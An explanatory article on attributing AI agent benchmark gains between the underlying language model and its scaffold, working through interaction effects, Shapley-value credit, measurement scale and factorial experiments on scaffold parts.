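# How models and scaffolds interact in AI agents, and why agent gains cannot be split cleanly between them

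## Agents, scaffolds and what it means for two factors to interact

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. The model only produces text. The software sends it a task, carries out the action specified in its reply (such as a web search, a command or a file edit), and calls it again with the result, repeating this until the task ends. Engineers call this software a scaffold, or harness. Programmers use scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work, and researchers also write small ones for experiments.

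Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each score belongs to a configuration, meaning one model paired with one scaffold, although people often quote it as if it belonged to the model alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports that switching only the scaffold changes scores on a well-known programming benchmark by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Scaffolds help some models more than others, and sometimes the same scaffold raises one model's score and lowers another's, so one cannot measure a scaffold's effect once and subtract it from every model's score.

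### What a scaffold contains

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of the field by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. It divides the scaffold into six parts: an interface that turns raw output into something the model can read, a manager for what enters the model's context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for records and files, and a layer of checks and limits. For example, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) paired an open model, Qwen3-32B, with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they had written themselves. They gave this agent a request concerning Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The request was to let programmers loop directly over the pages created by Paginator, a Django component that splits a long list into pages.

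The model received the scaffold's standing instructions, then the request. It first reasoned that it had to find where Django defines the Paginator, and that it needed a tool to do so. Nano-agent offered a shell, which lets a program run commands on a computer. The model wrote a structured request for a search command, and the scaffold ran the command and added the output to the conversation. In one attempt, the model searched a single file whose location it had guessed. In another, with identical settings, it searched the whole surrounding directory.

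A different scaffold would have offered different actions at this point. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found that they give the model between 0 and 37 tools. Aider is the one with no tools. Its user picks the files, and the model writes its edits as text, which Aider applies. AutoCodeRover gives the model eight search tools and no editing tools, and leaves the repair to a separate phase.

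Nano-agent's conversation kept everything the model had read or written, so it only grew. This works for a short task, but a long one overflows the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. The scaffold's context management then determines which parts of its earlier work the model still sees. Rombaut found that mini-swe-agent crashes at this point, SWE-agent drops older command outputs, and five of the 13 scaffolds replace them with a summary written by a model. Memory in the narrower sense means information that lasts beyond the session. Gemini CLI lets the model append notes to a file that later sessions load, while five other scaffolds carry nothing over.

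In the attempt that searched a single file, the model found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and the task failed. The attempt with the wider search read more of the surrounding code and succeeded. A review step might have prevented the failure. Aider, for example, runs an automatic code check and the project's tests after an edit, and if either fails, it sends the error messages back to the model, up to a set number of times. Other scaffolds add different steps. Cline separates a planning mode from an acting mode, and Agentless has the model write 20 candidate repairs independently and picks one by majority vote.

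The remaining parts concern time and persistence. A timeout stops a command that runs too long, a retry rule repeats a failed attempt, and a stopping rule ends the work, usually when the model signals that it has finished or has used up its budget of steps or money. AutoCodeRover allows at most 15 rounds of search. This limit doesn't affect a model that finds the right file in three rounds, but it cuts short one that needs twenty, so a single scaffold setting can affect two models differently.

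### The benchmarks

The evidence on models and scaffolds comes from a handful of benchmarks, three of which use questions with short answers that a program can check. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One of them asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) are closer to the work of an assistant. There are 466 of them, which call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and they are sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools needed.

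The programming benchmarks score a result by whether it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that SWE-bench gives the agent a problem reported in a real software project and uses automated tests to check its fix. The Django request comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have screened. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that spread over several files. Terminal-Bench gives the agent jobs to complete by typing commands into a terminal, and CORE-Bench requires it to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Unlike these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 places the agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal.

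### Two models in two scaffolds

Suppose a company has an old and a new model, and an old and a new scaffold, and runs all four combinations on one benchmark. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of tasks solved.

| Invented scores | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| New model | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| Gain from new model | +15 | +10 | |

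Each of the four scores is a cell. The model and the scaffold are the two factors, which the experimenter varies, and each has two levels, old and new. The main effect of a factor is the change in score from changing it, averaged over all levels of the other factor. Here the new model gains 15 points in one scaffold and 10 in the other, so its main effect is 12.5 points. The new scaffold gains 10 points with one model and 5 with the other, so its main effect is 7.5 points.

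The interaction is the amount by which the scaffold's effect differs from one model to the other:

interaction = (new model, new scaffold) − (new model, old scaffold) − (old model, new scaffold) + (old model, old scaffold)

With the invented scores, the interaction is 60 − 55 − 50 + 40 = −5. The new scaffold adds five fewer points to the new model's score than to the old model's. Likewise, the new model adds five fewer points in the new scaffold than in the old one (10 instead of 15). The formula is symmetric in the two factors, so the interaction is a property of the pair.

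Changing only the last cell, the score of the new model in the new scaffold, produces the other cases that matter:

| New model in new scaffold (invented) | New scaffold's effect on the new model | Main effect of scaffold | Interaction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +20 | +15 | +10 | the upgrades reinforce each other |
| 65 | +10 | +10 | 0 | no interaction |
| 60 | +5 | +7.5 | −5 | the upgrades overlap |
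| 52 | −3 | +3.5 | −13 | sign reversal |
| 45 | −10 | 0 | −20 | sign reversal and rank reversal |

A sign reversal is an interaction in which a scaffold change raises one model's score and lowers another's. If the new model scores 52 in the new scaffold, the change still adds ten points to the old model but takes three from the new one, so whether to recommend the scaffold depends on the model. A rank reversal occurs when two models swap order as the scaffold changes. If the new model scores 45 in the new scaffold, it is ahead by 15 points in the old scaffold and behind by five in the new. In this case, shown in the bottom row, the scaffold's main effect is also zero because it raises the old model's score by ten points and lowers the new model's by ten. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the scaffold did nothing.

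Either reversal can happen without the other. At 52, the new model still leads in both scaffolds, so the scaffold's effect changes sign but the ranking of the models stays the same. If the new scaffold instead raised the old model from 40 to 60 and the new model from 55 to 57, both models would gain but their ranking would flip.

### Why interactions are hard to measure

Real cells, unlike invented ones, have run-to-run variation, meaning that results can change when the same configuration runs again. The two Django attempts used the same model, scaffold and request. The researchers had also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or word fragment), to zero. In theory that makes a model's output repeatable, but in practice small numerical differences still arise in the software and hardware that run the model. The two attempts matched for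 93 tokens and differed at the 94th, where the model wrote in one that it would search for the class and in the other that it would check the source code. Benchmarks such as GAIA add further variation because, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out, agents retrieve live web results and chain many steps together.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies between identical runs. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Published improvements of two or three points fall within that range.

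Noise can also produce what looks like a rank reversal. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, ran eight agents through its tasks three times. Grok 4.6 beat GLM-5.3-Flash in the first two rounds but lost to it by about four points in the third, although nothing had changed between rounds. The first, second and last places stayed the same throughout, so repetition established the broad order, but neighbours in the ranking swapped places. Some benchmarks now require repeated runs. For example, *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five public trials per task.

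Estimates of interactions are noisier than estimates of main effects. Suppose the errors in the four cells are independent and each has variance s² (the average squared distance from the true value). Variances of independent quantities add whether the quantities themselves are added or subtracted. The interaction formula gives all four cells full weight, so its variance is 4s². A main effect is an average of two gains, which gives each cell a weight of one half, so its variance is s². Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which is not unusual, it takes sixteen times as many runs to reach the same precision relative to its size. Running all four configurations on the same tasks removes some of the noise from differences in task difficulty, but it does not reduce run-to-run variation.

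Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the typical standard deviation they observed of 1.5 points, an experimenter needs about nine full runs of each of two configurations to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. By the same rule, detecting a two-point interaction takes 18 runs of each of four configurations, or 72 runs in total, compared with 18 for the simple comparison.

Few researchers pay for that many. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, came close by using a single cheap task: agents had to improve the code of a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. With 52 runs per configuration, an upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 was worth 0.0152 in a scaffold called pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. These are the four cells for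 pi and OpenCode, leaving out runs that broke the task's data rules:

| Average score | OpenCode | pi | Gain from pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.7361 | −0.0039 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7455 | 0.7513 | +0.0058 |
| Gain from larger model | +0.0055 | +0.0152 | |

The interaction is 0.0097, with a standard error (the expected size of its error) of 0.0029. A single cell has a standard error of about half that, as it should. The scaffold pi does worse than OpenCode with the smaller model and better with the larger one, although the larger model does better in both scaffolds. The finding is fragile, and the researchers label the interaction exploratory. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, it had the same direction but could no longer be distinguished from noise. With three runs in each cell, the standard error would have been about 0.012, larger than the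 interaction.

An experimenter who fills all four cells can attempt this calculation, but often only two exist. Rombaut mentions an earlier comparison of agent behaviour between the OpenHands scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Prometheus scaffold running DeepSeek-V3, in which any difference could have come from either factor. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, but leading products for measuring the most that current systems can do, and those products change along with the models inside them. In the invented table, a company that replaced both the model and the scaffold at once would see its score rise from 40 to 60 and would have no figures for the cells in between. How many of those 20 points are credited to the model depends on which upgrade one imagines coming first.

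## Why the model's share of a gain has no single value

Four scores from one experiment show the problem. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, on HotpotQA with every combination of five scaffold parts. The two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One scaffold gives the model tools to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer. Another adds reflection, an instruction to ask itself after each search result whether it has learned anything useful. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words of the submitted answer overlap with those of the correct one.

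| F1 on HotpotQA | Tools | Tools and reflection | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.072 |
| Llama 70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |
| Gain from larger model | +0.085 | +0.229 | |

Suppose a developer starts with the 8B model and tools, and ends with the 70B model, tools and reflection. The score rises from 0.284 to 0.441, a gain of 0.157. If the developer changes the model first, the score rises to 0.369, so the model accounts for 0.085 of the gain, or 54%, and reflection for the other 46%. If the developer adds reflection first, the score falls to 0.212 and the larger model then raises it by 0.229, so the model accounts for 146% of the gain and reflection for −46%. The shares add up to 100% either way, but they depend on which upgrade comes first, an effect called order dependence.

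The gap between the model's two credits, 0.229 − 0.085 = 0.144, is the interaction, as it is for any four cells. More runs would make the four scores more precise but would not show which credit is right. The order in which a company made its changes doesn't settle it either, because a competitor that made the same two changes in the opposite order would have an identical agent with an identical score but would have to report a different share for the model.

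The arithmetic is the same for any four scores, but the ones in this table are uncertain. Liu ran the 70B model once per configuration, on 100 questions, with its parameters rounded to four bits each. The 8B model, however, averaged 0.233 with tools and 0.193 with reflection added over ten seeds (a seed is the number that starts a run's random choices). That drop is smaller than the one in the table, but chance alone would seldom produce it (p = 0.008). With those averages in place of the single runs, the model's share is 65% or 119%, depending on the order. If the 70B scores vary between seeds as much as the 8B scores do, the interaction in the table has a standard error of about 0.07, which puts it two standard errors from zero. So there is good evidence that reflection hurts the 8B model, but only weak evidence that it helps the 70B model.

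### Averaging over both orders

One response is to take the average of the two orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the general form of this rule in 1953, for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a group. Each member receives the amount by which they raise the payoff on joining, averaged over every order in which the group could assemble. Two upgrades can arrive in only two orders, so the formula is short:

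model's credit = ½ × [(new model, old scaffold) − (old model, old scaffold)] + ½ × [(new model, new scaffold) − (old model, new scaffold)]

The scaffold's credit is calculated the same way, with the model and scaffold swapped. For Liu's cells, the model's credit is the average of 0.085 and 0.229, which is 0.157, the entire gain. Reflection's credit is the average of 0.072 and −0.072, which is zero.

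The rule is the only way of dividing the full payoff that satisfies three conditions, or axioms, according to *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides on game theory by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. Symmetry requires that two upgrades that always add the same amount receive the same credit. The dummy-player condition requires that an upgrade that never changes the score receive no credit. Additivity requires that when one score is the sum of others, such as a benchmark's total over its two halves, an upgrade's credit on the total be the sum of its credits on the parts.

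The case of two upgrades shows why these conditions allow only one split. The gain is the sum of 0.085 that appears whenever the larger model is present, −0.072 that appears whenever reflection is present, and 0.144 that appears only when both are. Reflection has no effect on the 0.085, so the model gets all of it, and by the same reasoning reflection gets the whole −0.072. The 0.144 requires both upgrades, so they are interchangeable there, and symmetry gives each of them half, 0.072. By additivity, each upgrade's share is the sum of its parts, which is 0.157 for the model and zero for reflection.

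Only the equal split of the 0.144 interaction is open to dispute. Nothing about how the agent works makes half of it the model's, though an equal split makes sense for people bargaining over a payment. A developer who takes the model as given and designs scaffolds around it could assign the whole interaction to reflection, as the "model first" order does.

The average measures how much the larger model adds across these two scaffolds. In a two-by-two table, each upgrade's Shapley value equals its main effect, so it also hides a sign reversal. The dummy-player condition gives zero credit to an upgrade that does nothing, but an upgrade can also get zero credit because its gains and losses cancel. A developer who took reflection's zero credit to mean it had no effect, and kept it with the 8B model, would lose a quarter of that model's score.

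The interaction dividend, the part of a joint result that no smaller combination explains, avoids this loss of information. With two upgrades it equals the interaction, so the three numbers 0.085, −0.072 and 0.144 describe the whole table relative to its first cell. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, report both dividends and Shapley shares. They divided the work of search agents into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and giving the final answer. They then ran all 16 ways of filling these roles with the model from before or after reinforcement learning (training by reward). For one small Llama model, the Shapley shares of a 16-point gain were −23% for reasoning, 41% for deciding, 16% for queries and 66% for answers. The Shapley axioms allow negative shares.

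Other credit rules give different numbers. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models and defines each model's contribution by its Shapley value. Because a team of n models has 2ⁿ possible sub-teams, the paper estimates this value by leave-one-out, the drop in score when that model is removed from the full team. It reports that the estimate stays close to the exact value in its experiments, but the two are far apart in Liu's table. There, undoing the model upgrade lowers the score by 0.229 and undoing reflection lowers it by 0.072. These drops sum to 0.301, almost twice the gain that the two changes are supposed to share.

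### The choice of scale

Whether a model and a scaffold interact can depend on how we measure success. Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model from 50% to 70% of tasks solved, and a strong model from 90% to 95.5%. The weak model gains more in percentage points, 20 against 5.5. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the two gains are almost equal, because the scaffold multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3 in both cases. The strong model benefits more if we count failures, since the scaffold removes 55% of its failures and 40% of the weak model's.

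| Scale (invented scores) | Scaffold's gain, weak model | Scaffold's gain, strong model | Model's share, model first | Model's share, scaffold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5.5 | 88% | 56% |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.86 | 72% | 72% |
| Fall in logarithm of failure rate | 0.51 | 0.80 | 67% | 79% |

The last two columns show shares of the gain from replacing the weak model without the scaffold with the strong model with it. On the log-odds scale, the shares no longer depend on whether the model or the scaffold is changed first, while on the failure scale they still do, but in the opposite direction.

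Psychologists have faced the same problem. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) considers memory experiments with an interaction, where one group's recall falls faster than another's. Psychologists use recall to infer something they can't observe, such as the quality of the stored information, but nobody knows the exact curve that relates the two. Loftus drew four plausible curves for one set of results. The interaction carried over to the underlying quantity under two of them, disappeared under another, and reversed under the last.

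Loftus also showed that no order-preserving rescaling can remove a sign reversal or a rank reversal, because such a rescaling can change the distances between scores but not which of two scores is higher. In Liu's table, reflection lowers one model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 and raises the other's from 0.369 to 0.441, and the directions of these changes would be the same on every such scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call these interactions nonremovable, and found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the distinction 33 years after Loftus had explained it.

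The sizes of the effects, however, do depend on the scale. Reflection lowers the 8B model's score by 25% and raises the 70B model's by 20%, so the loss outweighs the gain when they are compared as ratios. On a logarithmic scale, reflection's Shapley share is −13% and the model's is 113%. Reflection's share of exactly zero therefore results from measuring in F1 points. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend Loftus's argument to conclude that the smallest of the two main effects and the interaction in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable.

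In larger tables an interaction can be nonremovable even though nothing crosses. Here is one of Loftus's invented examples, with models and scaffolds in place of his unnamed factors:

| Loftus's invented scores | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Middle model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Weak model | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The models rank in the same order in every scaffold, and the scaffolds rank in the same order for every model. Suppose that on some scale each score were the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. Since 0.70 exceeds 0.65, strong + B would exceed middle + C. Since 0.45 exceeds 0.35, middle + A would exceed weak + B. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms leaves strong + A greater than weak + C. But those scores are 0.50 and 0.55, so no such scale exists. This test, called double cancellation,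 applies to any table with at least three models and three scaffolds. Benchmarks are also subject to Loftus's caution that measured scores contain error, so they may pass the test when the true scores would fail it, or the reverse.

Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Wagenmakers and colleagues borrow an example from Loftus in which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h on a 100-kilometre drive saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. A driver who wants to arrive early cares about minutes, so the interaction is real for them. Likewise, a company that loses a fixed sum on each failed task can count in percentage points and ignore log-odds. The choice of scale becomes a problem when someone uses scores to support a claim about the models themselves, for instance that strong models make less use of a scaffold. If the only evidence is that their scores rise by fewer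 points near 100%, the difference may disappear on another scale.

### The choice of starting point

In a cooperative game, the value of each group of players is measured against the value of having no players. An agent has no counterpart to the empty group, because a scaffold without a model does nothing and has no score. Feng and colleagues have the same problem with an empty team of models, and by convention they set its score to a floor such as zero or the result of guessing. The choice of floor affects how much credit each model gets. In a team of four models answering questions with four options, using chance (25%) instead of zero as the floor lowers each model's Shapley value by 6.25 points.

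One can avoid an artificial floor by treating the players as upgrades from a working agent. Chandradevan and colleagues do this: their starting point is the agent before training, which already runs and has a score. But then somebody has to choose the starting agent, and the shares depend on the choice. Liu also ran both models with none of the five scaffold parts, and they scored 0.047 (8B) and 0.101 (70B). These are the model's shares of the gain for the same final agent, the 70B model with tools and reflection, from two different starts:

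| Starting agent | Total gain | Model's share, model first | Model's share, scaffold first | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B with tools | 0.157 | 54% | 146% | 100% |
| 8B with no scaffold parts | 0.394 | 14% | 58% | 36% |

When the comparison starts without scaffold parts, some of the credit that goes to the scaffold is for supplying an answer format. Liu points out that the tools component includes the command for submitting an answer, so configurations without it score near zero partly because the model has no set way to submit one.

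### Shares of variance

Studies that run many models in many scaffolds often report another percentage, the variance share, which is the fraction of the spread in scores associated with one factor. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, divides the spread into parts for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the variation between repeated runs. The same calculation on Liu's four cells, without repeated runs, gives 83% for the model, 17% for the interaction and 0% for reflection.

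Even here, the shares depend on how the interaction is assigned. *MedicalHarness* reports the interaction separately but also defines a "harness share" that contains the scaffold's part plus the whole interaction. By that definition, the scaffold's share in Liu's table is 17%. A model share defined the same way would be 100%, and the two would add up to 117% because the interaction would be counted twice.

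A more basic objection comes from genetics, where people had long argued over how much of a trait to credit to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argues that scientists who recognise this stop asking how much of a person's height comes from genes, and instead ask how much of the variation in height within a population goes with variation in genes. That question has a numerical answer, but he says they then forget that it is a different question.

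The new question has a numerical answer, but only for the population at hand. Lewontin calls the result a "local analysis" because it depends on which genotypes and environments are present and how common each one is. The same is true of Liu's scores. If the two scaffolds compared are tools and tools with reflection, the model accounts for 83% of the variance. If they are no scaffold parts and tools, the model accounts for 7% and the scaffold for 93%. The two calculations use the same models, questions and score, and differ only in the scaffolds compared. A study of several well-built scaffolds will therefore tend to find a smaller scaffold share than a study that includes a poor one.

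Lewontin also rejects the common reading of a factor's share as the variance that would remain if everything else stayed fixed. Suppose a laboratory sees the 83% and runs both Llama models in a single standard scaffold. With tools alone, the variance drops to about a quarter of what it was over the four cells. With tools and reflection, it rises by about three quarters, because the two models differ more in that scaffold than they do on average.

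This raises the question of which mix should count as standard. *Diversity and its causes*, a later review of Lewontin's work, suggests a uniform mix, a mix that suits the researcher's interests, or the mix that history has produced. Similarly, a researcher studying agents could give every scaffold equal weight, choose the scaffolds relevant to one decision, or weight them by how many people use them. All three choices are defensible, and they give different percentages. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, the philosopher Northcott (2006) writes that it is widely accepted that dividing credit makes no sense in a single case, but that in a population one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation than another. He then argues that the analysis of variance is a poor tool even for measuring that.

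### Quantities that have one value

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically (2026)* takes a more confident view. Its experiments cross models with scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks, which, it argues, allows each contribution "to be read directly from the results". Crossing does remove the confusion that arises when a company changes both factors at once. But the results are a table of cells, and a single contribution for each factor can be read from them only if there is no interaction. Otherwise one has to say which comparison one means. Several of them are perfectly well defined, and Liu's experiment, with its 32 scaffolds, supplies a value for each:

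| Question about the larger model | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| What does it add in the scaffold with tools only? | 0.085 |
| What does it add in the scaffold with tools and reflection? | 0.229 |
| What does it add if each model has its own best scaffold? | 0.157 |
| What does it add on average over the 16 scaffolds with tools? | 0.198 |
| What does it add on average over all 32 scaffolds? | 0.121 |

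The gain at a fixed scaffold is the relevant figure for a developer who has a scaffold and is thinking of switching models. In the SWE-bench results that Guo and colleagues collect, the scaffold listed as SWE-agent + tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, a gain of 24.2 points. However, a fixed scaffold may suit one of the models better. Liu's tools-only scaffold is the 8B model's best and one of the 70B model's worst among those with tools, so the gain there is the smallest of the 16. The 70B model still leads in all 16 comparisons, by 0.085 to 0.244. For many purposes, reporting that lead is more useful than giving the model a share of the gain.

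The gain between best scaffolds is suited to comparing what two models can do when engineers have adapted the software to each. In the figures that Guo and colleagues collect, the best scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 53.6% and the best for Claude Opus 77.6%, although the Opus scores mix versions 4 and 4.5. The difference of 24 points almost equals the gain at the fixed scaffold, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters here. Best scores are biased upward, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The 8B model's best score of 0.284 comes from one seed, and its ten-seed average in the same scaffold is 0.233. An experimenter should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another.

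Averaging the difference between two models over a stated set of scaffolds is useful when you don't know which scaffold people will use, but how meaningful the average is depends on which scaffolds are in the set. Liu's average over all 32 scaffolds is lower than the average over the 16 with tools because both models score close to zero without tools, which leaves little room for them to differ.

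Measuring the gain from a scaffold requires the same care. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured what written plans add in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Giving an agent a plan changes both the advice it has and the amount of text it reads, so they compared each plan with a text of the same length made of shuffled words from the shop's policies. Over 265 matched pairs of cells, plans raised the success rate by 7.17 points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The effect was largest for DeepSeek Flash and Qwen and near zero for Kimi, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any one model.

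Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier, a final check that can reject the agent's claim to have finished. It rejected 61% of the wrong results but also 17% of the correct ones. They find that the verifier is worth more than the plan only when accepting a wrong result does enough harm. Both effects are well defined, but ranking them requires a measure of that harm, which no benchmark includes.

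### How small the interaction must be

A rough share is good enough for a manager deciding whether to spend on a better model or a better scaffold if the interaction is small compared with the total gain. The model's two credits differ by the interaction, so its two shares differ by the interaction divided by the total gain. For the invented company in the previous section, whose score rose from 40 to 60 with an interaction of −5, the model's share is 75% or 50%, a gap of 25 percentage points. In the four cells of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the model's share of the gain from moving from the smaller GLM model in OpenCode to the larger one in pi is 49% or 135%. For Liu's table, the gap is 92 points.

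The interaction must be at most a tenth of the total gain, in either direction, for the model's share to vary by no more than ten percentage points with the order in which the model and scaffold are changed. The Shapley share then lies within five points of the share from either order. Checking this condition takes more runs when the gain is smaller. Suppose the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which Bjarnason and colleagues found to be typical. For a total gain of 20 points, the interaction must lie between −2 and 2, and an experimenter needs about nine runs of each of the four configurations to get a 95% interval that narrow. For a gain of five points, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, and each configuration needs about 140 runs. Dividing by a very small gain also makes the shares unstable. Chandradevan and colleagues report no shares when the total gain is under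 four points, which is four times what they regard as noise.

The interaction must also be small on the scale that matters to the user. A scaffold that raises one model's success rate from 50% to 52% and another's from 97% to 99% adds two percentage points to each, so there is no interaction on that scale. But it removes one in 25 of the first model's failures and two in three of the second's.

Geneticists gave Lewontin this kind of reply, saying that adding up separate effects is a first approximation, like keeping only the first terms of a mathematical series. He answered that such an approximation holds near the point where one makes it, so it cannot support conclusions about conditions far away. He added that a small measured interaction is little help if the study covered only a narrow range of environments. In Liu's cells, for example, going from the 8B model with no scaffold parts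 to the 70B model with tools raises the score by 0.322, with an interaction of 0.031, just under a tenth of the gain. The model's share is 17% or 26%, depending on which change is counted first, and those figures are close enough for a rough answer. But the effect of then adding reflection depends almost entirely on which model is running, so a developer could not conclude from the first result that scaffold parts and model size simply add up.

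## Factorial experiments on the parts of a scaffold

The examples so far treat the scaffold as one factor with two levels, old and new. A real scaffold has many parts, which can interact with each other as well as with the model. An experimenter can measure these interactions with a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. Five parts that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 scaffolds to test with each model.

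Few researchers do this. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, reviewed 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers, using language models for most of the annotation. Of the 226 experiments that compared scaffolds or their settings, 35 never changed the scaffold on its own, and 115 included a comparison that changed the model and the scaffold together. Liu's experiment, which supplied the four cells on reflection in the previous section, is unusual because it covers all 32 combinations.

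### Liu's 32 scaffolds

The five parts are planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each is a short block of text in the model's standing instructions. The tools block described earlier is the only one that lets the model do something new. The planning block asks the model to work out, before each action, what it still needs to know and how best to find it. The memory block asks it to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information, but stores nothing outside the conversation. Structured reasoning asks for the evidence, the gaps in it, a chain of reasoning and a next step. (Liu's abstract lists self-reflection and retrieval among the parts, but the prompts in the appendix are for structured reasoning and reflection.)

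Liu ran all 32 scaffolds in three settings: Llama 8B on HotpotQA, Llama 70B on HotpotQA, and Llama 8B on GSM8K. Liu also ran smaller checks on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight of the scaffolds.

The full scaffold was not the best in any of the three main settings. On HotpotQA, the 8B model averaged an F1 of 0.233 over ten seeds with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, the best scaffold combined tools, structured reasoning and reflection, and solved 43% of the problems, against 24% for all five parts (p = 0.010). The GSM8K comparison uses only one seed, and 43% is the highest of 32 scores, so some of the lead is probably luck. Baltes and Treude cite a similar result from coding agents. Lin and colleagues tested changes to an agent's tools, middleware, memory and system prompt, separately and together, and the agent solved more hard tasks with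 the memory changes alone than with all four combined.

Liu considered whether the extra parts do harm simply by making the instructions longer. In a control, meaningless padding of the same length replaced the real parts, and the scores fell from 0.198 and 0.177 to 0.031 and 0.024. Scaffolds without tools score about the same as the padded ones, so the control shows that real parts beat padding, but not whether a longer prompt harms an agent that already has tools.

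Liu also rewrote the blocks in three different wordings. Tools alone beat the full scaffold in all three, by 3%, 20% and 13%, but the ranking of the six scaffolds tested changed a lot, with rank correlations (a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1) between 0.14 and 0.49. The order of the blocks mattered too. In a preliminary test with planning and tools, the best order scored 62% higher than the worst. The measured effect of "planning" is therefore the effect of one paragraph in one position, and another paragraph might have a different effect.

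### Dividing credit among five parts

Five parts can join a scaffold in 5! = 120 orders, and each part's Shapley value is an average over all of them. As Feng and colleagues explain, the amount that a part adds depends only on which parts are already there, so one can group the orders by that preceding set:

Shapley value of part i = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [score(S with i) − score(S)]

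Here n is the number of parts and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With five parts, it is 1/5 when S is empty, 1/20 for each of the four single parts, 1/30 for each of the six pairs, 1/20 for each of the four triples, and 1/5 when S contains all four other parts. Each size of S therefore has a total weight of one fifth. For tools with the 8B model, the average gains for sizes 0 to 4 are 0.237, 0.145, 0.151, 0.170 and 0.183, and their average is 0.177.

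This table gives the same calculation for every part, from Liu's 32 single-seed scores on HotpotQA:

| Part (Llama 8B, F1) | Added to nothing | Added to tools alone | Added to the other four | Main effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 | | +0.183 | +0.162 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.004 |
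| Memory | +0.028 | −0.104 | −0.044 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.033 | −0.029 |

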